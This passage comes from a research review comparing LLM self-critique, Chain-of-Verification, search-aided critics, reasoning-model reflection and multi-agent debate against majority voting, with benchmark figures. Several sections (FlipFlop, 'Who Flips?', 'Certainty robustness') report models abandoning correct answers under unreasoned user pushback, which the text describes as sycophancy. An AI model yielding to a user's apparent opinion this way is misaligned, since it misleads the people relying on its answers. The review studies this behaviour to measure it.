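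The form of the question matters too. On a harder set of lists, open questions gave a precision of 22%, compared with 19% for yes/no questions. In the researchers' informal tests, ChatGPT tended to agree with the claim in a yes/no question whether or not it was true.

Comparing the answers with the draft can introduce new mistakes. In the paper's example, the draft mentions the United States' annexation of Texas in 1845, and the verification question is when Texas seceded from Mexico. The answer is 1836, which the paper treats as an inconsistency that the model should detect. But both dates are right, because Texas seceded from Mexico nine years before it joined the United States, so an objection here would be a false alarm.

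Dhuliawala and colleagues compared the method with single answers, but not with a vote among several answers or another use of the same amount of compute. To test whether shorter answers score better, they cut another model's biographies to ten sentences. This raised its score by only 1.4 points, so brevity alone probably doesn't explain the gain.

### Falsehoods that a model repeats

Both methods assume that a model which states something false will say something different when questioned. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested a simple form of this assumption in *Too Consistent to Detect* by asking models the same science and trivia questions repeatedly. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 random samples had the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer.

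As models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors fell sharply, while self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If this trend continues, self-consistent errors will make up a growing share of the remaining mistakes.

A detector that measures disagreement between samples did no better than chance on the self-consistent errors, which is almost true by definition because the samples all agree. In a more informative test, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true, a simple kind of self-critique. They measured how often a wrong answer looked more suspicious than a right one, where 0.5 is chance. This score ranged from 0.67 to 0.85 for inconsistent errors, but only from 0.53 to 0.75 for self-consistent ones.

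Newer models may be especially prone to this problem. According to *aiXamine* (2026), GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5 score highly on a test of self-consistency, but their results on tests of factual accuracy don't match those scores.

Asking the same question again is a weaker test than asking different questions about the same fact. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) examines cases where a model can state two facts correctly on their own but fails to combine them. For Llama-3.1-8B, a detector based on repeated sampling scored only 0.59 on these errors. Chain-of-Verification should be more likely to catch them because it asks about each fact separately.

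If a model consistently gets a fact wrong, asking it separate questions won't help. A different model might catch the error, because models often make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that, of the questions to which Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave the same wrong answer, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. Another option is to give the critic evidence to check the claim against.

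### Looking up the evidence

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) gave the critic a search engine. The model first answers from memory. It then writes search queries, reads short extracts from the results, critiques the answer and revises it, for up to three rounds. The researchers also ran the loop without the search engine, so the model had to supply the evidence from memory.

They tested ChatGPT on 500 questions from each of three sets. The table averages its scores across the sets. The scores are again called F1, but here F1 measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer.

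| | No critic | With critic |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 62.1 | 64.4 |
| Web search | 61.6 | 69.8 |

Questioning claims from memory added 2.3 points, and giving the critic search results added another 5.4. A vote over ten samples scored 64.6, so the critic without search did no better. For text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, critique added nothing without search and 5.6 points with it.

Search without a critic gave no gain on average, but its effect differed greatly between the sets. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, search alone raised ChatGPT's score from 42.8 to 50.2 and the critic with search raised it to 52.9, so most of the improvement came from the evidence. On TriviaQA, search alone lowered the score from 79.2 to 69.8, while the critic with search raised it to 81.7. One possible reason is that ChatGPT could already answer most of the trivia questions and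 the short extracts distracted it, whereas the critic used them only to check an existing answer.

Looking things up did not stop the loop from changing some right answers to wrong ones. On AmbigNQ, a set of ambiguous questions, the loop raised exact matches with the reference answer from 51.8% to 62.0%. When the researchers let it revise only wrong answers, the figure reached 69.6%. These figures imply that the ordinary loop fixed up to 37% of wrong answers and spoiled up to 15% of right ones.

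*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a replication on newer models. It tested Chain-of-Verification, CRITIC and other methods on models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. On HotpotQA, the models averaged 80.8% with a plain prompt. Chain-of-Verification raised this by 2.3 points, but simply telling the models to reason step by step raised it by 2.5. RARR, which searches for evidence and revises the answer to fit it, gained 4.7 points. The clearest comparison of results with and without external tools is for Reflexion, which lost 11.2 points without them and gained 7.2 with them.

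These results support the 2023 finding that evidence matters more than questioning, but they are rough. Each set had only about 100 questions, and some figures in the text don't match the tables. The large gains on GPQA, a set of hard four-option science questions, are also suspicious. Chain-of-Verification, for example, raised accuracy from 18.6% to 37.4%, but the starting score is below the 25% expected from random guessing. The plain prompt may have produced answers in a format that the scoring didn't recognize.

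More recent models still benefit from search without a critic. In *HalluHard* (2026), search cut the hallucination rate of GPT-5.2 in its thinking mode from 53.8% to 38.2%. With search, Claude Opus 4.5's rate fell from 85.6% to 29.2% on medical guidelines but rose slightly on programming, from 25.7% to 29.0%. A fair test of a critic that uses search therefore also gives the baseline generator a search engine.

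### Checking claims against a text

When the generator and the critic both have the source text, any improvement must come from the checking. George and Stuhlmüller (2023) of Elicit, which makes a research assistant, studied this case in *Factored Verification*. They wanted to find unsupported statements in summaries of academic papers.

The method splits a summary into claims and checks each one separately against the source. It then multiplies the probabilities that the claims are correct, so ten claims at 95% each give the summary a 60% chance of having no errors. On a benchmark of summaries with and without subtle hallucinations, ChatGPT classified 61.2% correctly when it reasoned about the whole summary and 71.2% when it checked each claim in a separate prompt. Listing and checking all the claims in a single prompt gave only 63.3%, which suggests that, as with Chain-of-Verification,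 checking claims separately is important. For GPT-4, the gain over reasoning about the whole summary was less than one point.

The models then received eight abstracts and a question, wrote a summary, and revised it in response to the critic's objections. Reported hallucinations per summary fell from 1.26 to 0.69 for GPT-4 and from 2.32 to 1.43 for Claude 2. But they rose by more than a third when GPT-4 received a simpler prompt to find and correct its own false claims without checking them one by one.

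The size of these reductions is uncertain because the same automated method produced the objections and counted the hallucinations. When the researchers inspected about a hundred claims, they agreed with every "supported" verdict but with only 66% of the objections. Removing a true claim that the critic flagged lowers the count as much as removing a false one.

A study with human-made reference answers shows this drawback more clearly. In *Reasoning vs. Critic-Based Verification for Biomedical Relation Extraction with Large Language Models*, Assi, Karabadji and colleagues (2026) had models read 75 abstracts from BioRED, a biomedical dataset, and list relations between genes, diseases and drugs. They then used a critic prompt to check whether the text explicitly supported each relation, with instructions to look for negation ("does not treat"), speculation ("might interact") and reversed direction.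 The method deleted every relation that failed and could not add new ones, so it could lower recall but not raise it.

With Llama-3.2, a small open model, the critic cut false positives from 1,089 to 452. It also removed almost a third of the true relations the model had found, lowering recall from 9.0% to 6.2%. The counts of true relations in the table are calculated from the reported precision figures.

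| Model and first prompt | False relations, before and after critic | True relations, before and after critic |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, instructions only | 1,089 to 452 | about 57 to 39 |
| Llama-3.2, one worked example | 395 to 234 | about 59 to 52 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, one worked example | 95 to 7 | about 47 to 20 |

Adding one worked example to Llama's first prompt removed more false positives than the critic did, without losing any true relations. Models often extracted a correct relation but described it in words such as "results in" instead of using one of BioRED's categories, and the scoring counted it as false. Many of the original errors were therefore probably not hallucinations.

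With Claude, the critic raised precision from 33.1% to 74.1%, the highest figure in the study. But it also deleted more than half of the true relations, and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from about 12% to 6%. Some of the wrongly deleted relations came from sentences in which a long phrase separated the drug from the verb.

Someone adding relations to a medical database might accept losing some true ones to keep false ones out, but someone searching for every known interaction of a drug would not. Claude's extended thinking mode, which reasons at length before answering, gave an intermediate result without a critic, producing 31 false relations and about 39 true ones.

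## Prompting experiments: self-critique of reasoning

In most early experiments, models overlooked mistakes in their own reasoning, and they often made correct solutions wrong while looking for faults. This happened even though a reasoning mistake should be easier to catch than a false fact, because the model already has all the information it needs to check its work.

### Self-Refine

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) made an early case for self-critique in *Self-Refine*. Their method prompts one model for an answer, then for feedback on it, then for a revision. The feedback prompt includes worked examples that point to a particular phrase and suggest a change. For instance, the feedback on a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop is that the loop is slow and that a formula gives the sum directly. The model sees its earlier drafts and feedback in each round, and the process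 runs for at most four rounds.

The researchers tested this on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. The largest gains came on tasks where quality is a matter of preference. Judges preferred GPT-4's refined conversational replies to its first replies 74.6% of the time. The share of programs GPT-4 sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%. On school arithmetic problems, however, GPT-4's score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1% and ChatGPT's from 74.8% to 75.0%, while GPT-3.5's stayed at 64.1%.

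ChatGPT's feedback found no problems in 94% of its arithmetic solutions. About a quarter of the solutions were wrong, so it must have approved at least three quarters of the wrong ones. The gain rose to more than 5 points when an outside source told the models whether an answer was wrong.

On the other tasks, the content of the feedback mattered. ChatGPT sped up 27.5% of programs with specific feedback and 24.8% when it revised without any. On a task that required reversing a review's sentiment, it scored 43.2 with feedback and zero without. The zero suggests that the feedback supplied instructions missing from the first prompt, as in the sentence-writing task.

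### Self-critique without the answer key

Other papers from 2023 did report large gains on reasoning, of about 7 points on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and about 15 points on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Huang and colleagues traced these gains to loops that stopped once the answer was right, and ran the same kind of loop with and without that stopping rule. The model answered, reviewed its answer, and then answered again after seeing the review, for up to two rounds.

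| Model and questions | One answer | Loop that stops when the answer is right | Two rounds without the known answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

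The 89.7% on CommonSenseQA is less impressive than it looks. Each question has five options, so a program that was told when its answer was wrong and then guessed twice among the other four would fix half of the errors on average. Starting from GPT-3.5's 75.8%, this guessing would raise accuracy to 87.9% without any reasoning.

Without the known answer, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the same test fell to 38.1% after one round, so the loop changed at least half of its right answers to wrong ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in this test often look relevant, so an instruction to find problems pushes the model towards one of them. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time. When it changed an answer, it went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right.

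The instruction in these runs implied that the answer had problems, so the researchers also tried more neutral wordings on two other models. Llama-2's score on GSM8K still fell from 62.0% to 36.5% when the prompt said that its answer "could be either correct or incorrect". GPT-4-Turbo, asked to verify its answer and explain, scored 91.5% before and 91.0% after, a difference of one question in 200. No wording improved on the first answer. For the strongest model, the result is closer to no effect than to harm, although the paper's title says that models "cannot" correct their reasoning.

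### Finding a mistake and fixing it

A model could fail at self-critique because it can't find its mistakes or because it can't repair them. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested the two abilities separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that PaLM 2, a Google model, had written for five kinds of puzzle, and marked the first wrong step in each. In one solution, the model is sorting four words alphabetically and drops "hypochlorite" at the fourth step. People can easily see such mistakes, and annotators without special training agreed almost perfectly on where they were.

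Five models then had to name the first wrong step or say there was none. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9% correct when it judged each step in a separate prompt. Letting it reason about each step before judging had erratic effects, with 90.7% correct on puzzles about tracking shuffled objects and 10.3% on logical deductions. Checking steps separately also made models more likely to report mistakes in flawless solutions, perhaps because each extra question adds another chance of a false alarm. Claim-by-claim checking, which worked well for facts, may carry the same risk when an answer is long.

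To test whether PaLM 2 could repair its reasoning, the researchers gave it the location of the first mistake. The model kept the steps before it, wrote a different version of the faulty step and continued from there. For comparison, it also restarted from randomly chosen steps.

| Puzzle | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers spoiled, true location |
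|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% |
| Closing brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

Knowing the location roughly doubled the fix rate on most puzzles, so finding mistakes was a real bottleneck. But PaLM 2 still failed to repair more than half of its wrong answers on every puzzle, and part of what it did repair came from simply trying again. It also spoiled some right answers, because a solution can contain a faulty step and still end in the right place. (The last column rests on fewer than 100 solutions per puzzle.)

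The researchers calculated that the rates for shuffled objects would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 68.6% but lower another's from 99% to 92.8%, as the accounting rule predicts. They simulated critics of varying quality and found that, on most puzzles, gains exceeded losses once the critic located about 60 to 70% of mistakes correctly. A small classifier they trained to locate mistakes reached at most 38% on a type of puzzle it had not seen in training.

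### How a challenge alone changes answers

A model may also abandon an answer without finding any fault in it. In the FlipFlop experiment (*Are You Sure?*, 2023), Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues had ten models answer questions on science, law, logical fallacies and other subjects. A simulated user then expressed doubt without giving a reason. The models changed their answers 46% of the time, and accuracy fell by an average of 17 points.

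The size of the drop depended heavily on how the challenge was worded. It was 8.1 points after "Are you sure?", 22.9 after "I don't think so, are you sure?" and 22.8 after a claim that a teacher had called the answer wrong. It also varied by model, from 35.1 points for Claude 1.3 to 6.4 for GPT-4 and 5.5 for PaLM 2. These results suggest that the models were partly responding to the user's apparent opinion, a tendency known as sycophancy. A critique loop can trigger the same response if its instruction sounds like disapproval.

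Still, every model changed a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones, but 88.4% of its initial answers were right. At those rates, it would lose about 9 percentage points of accuracy by changing right answers and regain only 3.5 even if every wrong answer it changed became right.

How easily an argument sways a model may depend on the subject. When *Who Flips?* (2026) confronted models with plausible arguments for wrong answers, the models changed their answers more often on questions about professional law, security studies and moral disputes than on mathematics. A model can check a mathematical objection by redoing the calculation, but it can't check most legal arguments that way.

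### Scoring a critique by its correction

A critic can give the right verdict for a bad reason. Human assessors who examined critiques from an earlier benchmark rated about a third of those with a correct verdict as low quality. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore scored each critique by whether the corrected solution that followed was right.

Six models each solved questions from eight sets, five in mathematics and three in multiple-choice science, then criticised and corrected their own solutions. In a separate test, called cross-critique, they criticised and corrected other models' solutions, about half of which were right. The table shows average accuracy across the eight sets.

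| Model | Own first solution | After self-critique | After cross-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56.0% | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6% | 62.5% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0% | 61.0% | 57.2% |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 54.1% | 55.1% |
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 62.6% | 65.6% |

Self-critique lowered the average accuracy of all five models other than o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Most of the loss came from two of the science sets, GPQA and MMLU-STEM. On the other six sets, the average change for these five models ranged from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 0.2. Some of the losses on the science sets are suspiciously large. For example, Qwen2.5-72B-Math fell from 86.3% to 50.7% on MMLU-STEM, and errors in extracting the revised answers for scoring could explain part of the drop.

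In cross-critique, all six models raised the accuracy of the solutions they received from about 50%. By the accounting rule, those solutions were easier to improve than a model's own, which were right more often. A more useful comparison is between the first and last columns of the table, which show that four of the six models would have scored higher by ignoring those solutions and solving the problems themselves. Only Mistral Large and o1-mini gained from having the other model's solutions.

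The gain from self-critique for o1-mini should also be treated with caution. Before self-critique, it scored 68.1% on ARC, a set of school science questions, while the other models scored between 86.7% and 94.3%. On College Math it scored 20.1%, and the others scored at least 40.1%. Self-critique brought it close to the others on both sets, but this looks more like the model fixing badly presented answers than finding mistakes. On the remaining sets, its score fell by an average of 2.9 points.

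Repeating the critique seldom helped. Over further rounds, Llama, Mistral Large and Qwen2.5-72B-Math got steadily worse, Qwen2.5-72B stayed about the same, and o1-mini kept its gains.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, often checking or revising what they have written. The negative result of 2023 no longer fully holds for these models. On mathematics and logic, revision now tends to produce small gains instead of losses.

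In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured revision within a single output. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-20b, on five sets of mathematics problems. Another model marked every point where a solution reached a possible final answer, and the researchers counted everything after the first such point as reflection.

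Final answers were 1.4 to 3.5 points more accurate than first answers, and reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens. More than 90% of reflections confirmed the answer already reached, and for most models, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where checking would be more valuable.

This measure leaves out mistakes that a model corrects before reaching its first answer, so it understates how much models correct themselves. It still shows that rechecking a finished answer adds little. Training two ordinary models on solutions with more reflection in them raised accuracy by about 4 points, but nearly all of this gain came from better first answers.

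Reasoning models may revise more readily partly because of the text they learn from. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted identical errors either in a user's message or in a model's own unfinished reply. Fourteen open models without reasoning training were on average 64.5% less successful at correcting the error when it appeared to be their own. Adding "Wait" after the error removed most of this gap. Such words are almost absent from ordinary chatbots' training data but common in data produced by reasoning models.

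Tests with planted errors exaggerate how much it helps to present a draft to the critic as someone else's work. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

Recent models also show gains when the critique comes in a separate call. Stav and colleagues found that Google's Gemini Pro models improved on every test set, though most gains were small. Gemini 3 Pro Preview went from 97% to 100% on the logic puzzles and from 84.0% to 85.1% on multiple-choice reasoning questions. On the multiple-choice questions, it corrected a quarter of its wrong answers but changed 3.5% of its right answers to wrong ones.

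Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, were much less stable. The model corrected 16% of its wrong answers but changed 27% of its right ones to wrong ones. Accuracy rose from 34.2% to 35.4% only because it had started with many more wrong answers than right ones. Stav and colleagues found larger gains on the kinds of reasoning task whose answers two other models rated as easier to verify.

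Models still differ in how well they resist a challenge that gives no reasons. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, asked four recent models 200 reasoning and mathematics questions, then challenged their answers with prompts such as "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong!" Some models gave up correct answers, while others resisted strongly. Their accuracy before the challenge did not fully explain the difference.

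Long reasoning doesn't always protect a model's final answer from repeated pushback. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026), Qwen3-32B gave wrong final answers under this pressure even when its written reasoning still reached the correct answer. A critic that read only the reasoning would have missed these errors. Two other reasoning models, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B, rarely gave in on the same questions.

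## Controlled comparisons: debate between models against repeated sampling

A model that rereads its own solution often misses its mistakes, but another copy of the model may have solved the problem differently and reached another answer. In peer debate, the copies exchange answers, and the gains reported in early experiments were large. But a debate also produces many answers to the same question, and in most later tests a majority vote over the same number of independent answers did as well as debate or better.

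### The original debates

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) sets out the version of peer debate that many later comparisons use. Copies of one model exchange answers and revise them for a fixed number of rounds.

In one example, a treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy guesses the number of rubies and gets a total of 225 gems. The other correctly gets 595. After reading both solutions, the first copy corrects the number of rubies but miscounts the emeralds and answers 560. After the next exchange, both copies answer 595.

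The main experiments used three copies of ChatGPT, which each gave an initial answer and then took part in two exchanges, for nine responses per question. On sums with six two-digit numbers, debate scored 81.8%, compared with 67.0% for a single answer and 69.0% for a majority vote. On school arithmetic problems (GSM8K), debate scored 85%, compared with 77% for a single answer and 81% for a majority vote. The four-point gain over the majority vote could easily be due to chance, because the test had only about 100 problems.

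Debate also seemed to help with facts. When the model wrote biographies of 524 computer scientists, accuracy against reference facts rose from 66.0% for a single copy to 73.8% after debate. The researchers observed that copies tended to disagree about facts they were unsure of, and then left those facts out. Prompts that made the copies slower to change their answers led to longer debates and better final answers.

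The baseline was weak. On the arithmetic problems, the vote used three answers while the debate used nine. The study didn't compare debate with repeated sampling on the biographies.

### Matching the compute

Huang and colleagues repeated the GSM8K experiment on the full test set and found that debate was less accurate than a vote over the same number of samples. Debate scored 83.0%, and the second exchange of answers did not improve accuracy. A vote over only three samples scored 82.5%, and a vote over six scored 85.3%. They concluded that debate is better described as another way of reaching agreement among several answers than as criticism.

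Comparing debate with repeated sampling at an equal number of responses still favours debate, because it doesn't count the tokens each copy uses to read the others' answers. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) calculates this number for a model with a fixed number of tokens for everything it reads and writes. If n copies each send messages of m tokens, every copy has (n − 1)m fewer tokens for reasoning, or 2,000 fewer with five copies and 500-token messages. Debate can beat a vote among copies that never communicate only if the copies gain more from reading the messages than they lose by reasoning less, so it can't do better when the messages contain nothing useful.

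The way an experiment limits compute can also affect the result. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) describes an earlier test of seven methods, including debate, in which voting performed best. That test capped every method at 20 queries or 10,000 tokens, but methods under the same cap can use very different amounts of compute. *Sample More, Reflect Less* instead measures how much compute each method uses and compares it with repeated sampling that uses exactly the same amount. With models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, two self-critique methods, Self-Refine and Reflexion, performed worse than repeated sampling.

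*PACE* (2026) reports that Nguyen and colleagues found voting matched or beat debate in 93% of settings with equal token windows. Tran and Kiela found that a single model also matched or beat debate when it had the same number of tokens to think with.

### Debate and voting across 23 models

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared debate with voting on 23 open models from eleven families, with 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters. In the debates, three copies of each model answered 100 questions per test and revised their answers twice. The baseline was a vote over nine independent answers from the same model. The table shows average accuracy.

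| Test | Single model | Debate | Vote over nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic expressions | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School arithmetic problems | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate beat a single model by 3.3 to 6.6 points on every test except the easy arithmetic. Compared with voting over repeated samples, it tied on three tests and lost by 2.3 points on common sense. The gain over a single model may be overstated, because the single model was asked to double-check its own answer instead of being shown other copies' answers. After that request, Llama-3.2-3B, one of the smallest models, scored 17% on MMLU's four-option questions, below the 25% expected from guessing.

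Debate and voting generated almost the same number of tokens, but debate used 3.4 times as many in total because every copy of the model had to reread the growing discussion. With that many tokens, voting could have used about 30 independent answers instead of nine. Reading a token usually takes less time than writing one, so debate took only 1.6 times as long to run.

The researchers also found two technical faults that could have reversed their conclusions. In some debates, the discussion exceeded the model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once, and the model returned an empty answer, which counted as wrong. Before they fixed this, debate trailed voting by 1.84 points in a comparison across models and tests. Afterwards the gap was 0.06 points. The other fault favoured debate on the GPQA science questions, where several reasoning models had too few tokens to finish a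 long solution. Debate led voting by 3.2 points under that limit, but with the full allowance debate scored 54.3% and voting 54.9%.

Their biography result is less convincing. Debate reached 55.6% precision, compared with 54.6% for a single model and 64.6% for sampling. The sampling figure comes from pooling the claims in nine separate drafts. Pooling doesn't remove false claims, so it isn't clear why nine drafts should be so much more accurate than one. The researchers attribute part of the gap to the way pooling affects the score. They did not combine the nine drafts into a single biography, which is what a user would need.

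Debate corrected more answers than it spoiled. Of the copies' individual answers, 7.6% went from wrong to right and 4.0% from right to wrong. Under the urn model of Choi, Zhu and Li, these changes should cancel out on average, so real debates can do better than that model predicts. Still, many corrections may come from a copy in the minority adopting a majority answer that was already right. This improves the copy's score but doesn't change the result of the vote.

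Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. In ten teams made up of different models, the average accuracy of a vote over the three models' answers rose from 84.6% before any exchange to 87.2% after one, then stayed about the same in further rounds.

### Testing whether peers' reasoning matters

These corrections might come from the other copies' arguments, or simply from a second attempt at the question. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, designed an experiment to separate the two. Ten copies of a small model answered each question, revised their answers twice and then voted. The researchers varied what each copy saw when it revised:

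- In debate, it read the answers and reasoning of its nine peers.
- In self-correction, it received the same request to revise but saw only its own previous answer.
- In the noise condition, it read its peers' reasoning about unrelated problems.

Comparing debate with the noise condition isolates the value of relevant reasoning. Both add other copies' text to the prompt, but that text concerns the question only in debate. If the other copies supply useful arguments, debate should beat noise. Comparing noise with self-correction gives an idea of how much the added text matters by itself.

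The two tests were GSM-Hard, which puts larger and less common numbers into school arithmetic problems, and MMLU-Hard, which covers difficult subjects such as college physics and formal logic.

| Model and test | One answer | Debate | Noise | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
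| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Debate scored below self-correction in all six rows, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. It beat noise only once, by 1.3 points. It used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens as self-correction.

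The noise control isn't perfect. Reasoning about another problem can contain a useful calculation or the right answer format, so noise may have helped in ways that random text would not. The noise prompts were also shorter than the debate prompts, because copies wrote more when responding to relevant arguments. Even so, Qwen did significantly better on GSM-Hard when its prompt contained reasoning about a different problem than when it contained its peers' work on the same problem.

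Debate worked badly for Ministral on GSM-Hard. In the last round, its copies corrected 10.7% of their wrong answers but changed 70.0% of their right ones to wrong ones. If those rates held, repeated revision would move accuracy towards g/(g + h), or about 13%, where g is the first rate and h the second. At the end, 14.4% of the copies' individual answers were right. Qwen's copies corrected 18.8% of their wrong answers and changed 6.9% of their right ones to wrong ones, so debate improved their answers, but revising without peers worked at least as well.

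Reading peers' answers also made the copies agree more. On MMLU-Hard, an average of 90.1% of Qwen's copies gave the most common answer after debate, compared with 81.7% after self-correction, but the debating teams were less accurate. Showing each copy two peers instead of nine cut the number of tokens by more than half and left accuracy at 60.7%.

The "self-correction" condition used ten copies and a vote, so its name can mislead. Its results show a large benefit from revision, at least for Qwen on GSM-Hard. In the first round, at least one of the ten copies had the right answer on only 39.7% of problems, so no vote over those answers could have reached 61.0%. Part of this gain may come from the first prompt, which told the model to be concise and use at most four lines. A single copy given more room and asked to check its work scored 43.5%, up from 25.6%. On MMLU-Hard, a single copy of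 Qwen prompted this way scored 66.7% and used 619 tokens, while the ten-copy debate scored 60.7% and used 17,401.

A limit on answer length also distorted one early result. With a limit of 350 tokens on MMLU-Hard, 82.2% of Ministral's answers in the last round of debate were unreadable because they were cut off, and debate appeared to be 26.3 points worse than self-correction. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, which was used for the MMLU-Hard rows in the table, the gap was 3.3 points.

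### Disagreement that leaves answers unchanged

If copies of a model agree too readily, a developer might instruct them to be more critical. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) tested the effect of such instructions on newer models, including three versions of GPT-5.6. Groups of two or three models debated 50 survey questions on political and social issues. For each reply, a model was told to be friendly, told to be hostile, or given no instruction about tone. It then reported how much it agreed with the message it was answering and gave its current answer to the original question.

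Tone had a large effect on stated agreement. Depending on the group, models strongly agreed with the previous message in 70.7% to 96.3% of friendly replies but only 9.5% to 19.3% of hostile ones. A separate model that judged the replies without seeing these labels mostly confirmed them, so the hostile instruction changed what the models wrote.

Qian found that the models rarely changed their choices. Each model's first and last choices matched in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. In a further test, one model received a secret instruction to argue against the other's conclusion. The share of replies in which the other model strongly agreed fell from 50.0% to 6.3%, but that model changed its choice in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in ordinary debates. Changes were more common in the few cases where one model pushed back and the other then strongly agreed. The second model switched its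 choice in 55% to 100% of those cases.

These questions have no right answers, and Qian did not measure accuracy. A model that keeps its opinion under pressure isn't making a mistake, as it would be if it refused to correct a faulty subtraction. The results therefore don't show how often debate would fix errors, and models may respond differently to an objection they can check. The results do show that a transcript full of disagreement is poor evidence that the models have reconsidered anything. Someone testing a hostile critic should count how many answers it changes and check whether the new answers are better.

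### Errors that models share

A peer's answer is useful as criticism only if it differs from the original. Suppose a generator gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, and its peer also gets 200 wrong. If their errors are independent, the peer is right on 160 of the 200 questions the generator missed. But if the peer also misses 60% of those 200, it is right on only 80. Even a generator that always recognised the better answer could then correct only 80 of its 200 errors by adopting its peer's answer.

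Methods that choose among existing answers, such as voting, cannot exceed this limit. A debate can in principle exceed it, because a model might notice a faulty step in another's solution even though its own solution is wrong too. Du and colleagues found cases in which every copy of the model started with a wrong answer and the debate still ended with the right one. They did not report how often this happened, or whether debate corrected wrong answers more often than having the copies try again.

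Copies of the same model are likely to share many errors. Different models share fewer, as Tan and colleagues found for falsehoods that a model repeats, so mixing models should give a debate more disagreements to examine.

Ferreira and colleagues found some evidence that debate benefits from mixing different models. When the majority was wrong after the first round, mixed teams overturned it 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical copies. But voting can also benefit from models making different mistakes. Across 80 teams of three different models, debate averaged 88.4% accuracy, while a vote over nine independent answers from the same three models averaged 89.4%. The gap was almost the same on a second set of questions.

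Mixing different models helped weaker models most. In 19 cases, debating teams beat their best member working alone by at least 10 points, with an average gain of 13.5. Voting gained 16.4 points in those cases, even though the researchers had chosen the cases because debate did well. Adding a different model does not guarantee a better team, because accuracy depended mainly on how strong the members were. Teams of three strong models averaged 93.7% in debate, compared with 75.6% for teams of three weak ones.

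Giving copies of one model different personalities was a poor substitute for using different models. Ferreira and colleagues had the copies play characters such as a Roman jurist and a street-smart gambler, and accuracy fell on most tests. Teams with three nearly identical characters lost the most accuracy, including 7.3 points on common-sense questions. The researchers suggest that playing any role takes up some of a small model's capacity. The loss was smaller for more capable models.

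Debate won some comparisons. Teams of three strong models beat the corresponding vote by 0.44 points, and five-member teams with two copies of their weakest model won by 2.8 points on MMLU. With so many combinations of teams and tests, a few wins could be luck. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) also found that debate did slightly better than voting on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out. According to Qian's summary, Wunderlich and colleagues (2026) found that debate or other ways of combining answers did better at some budgets and voting did better at others.

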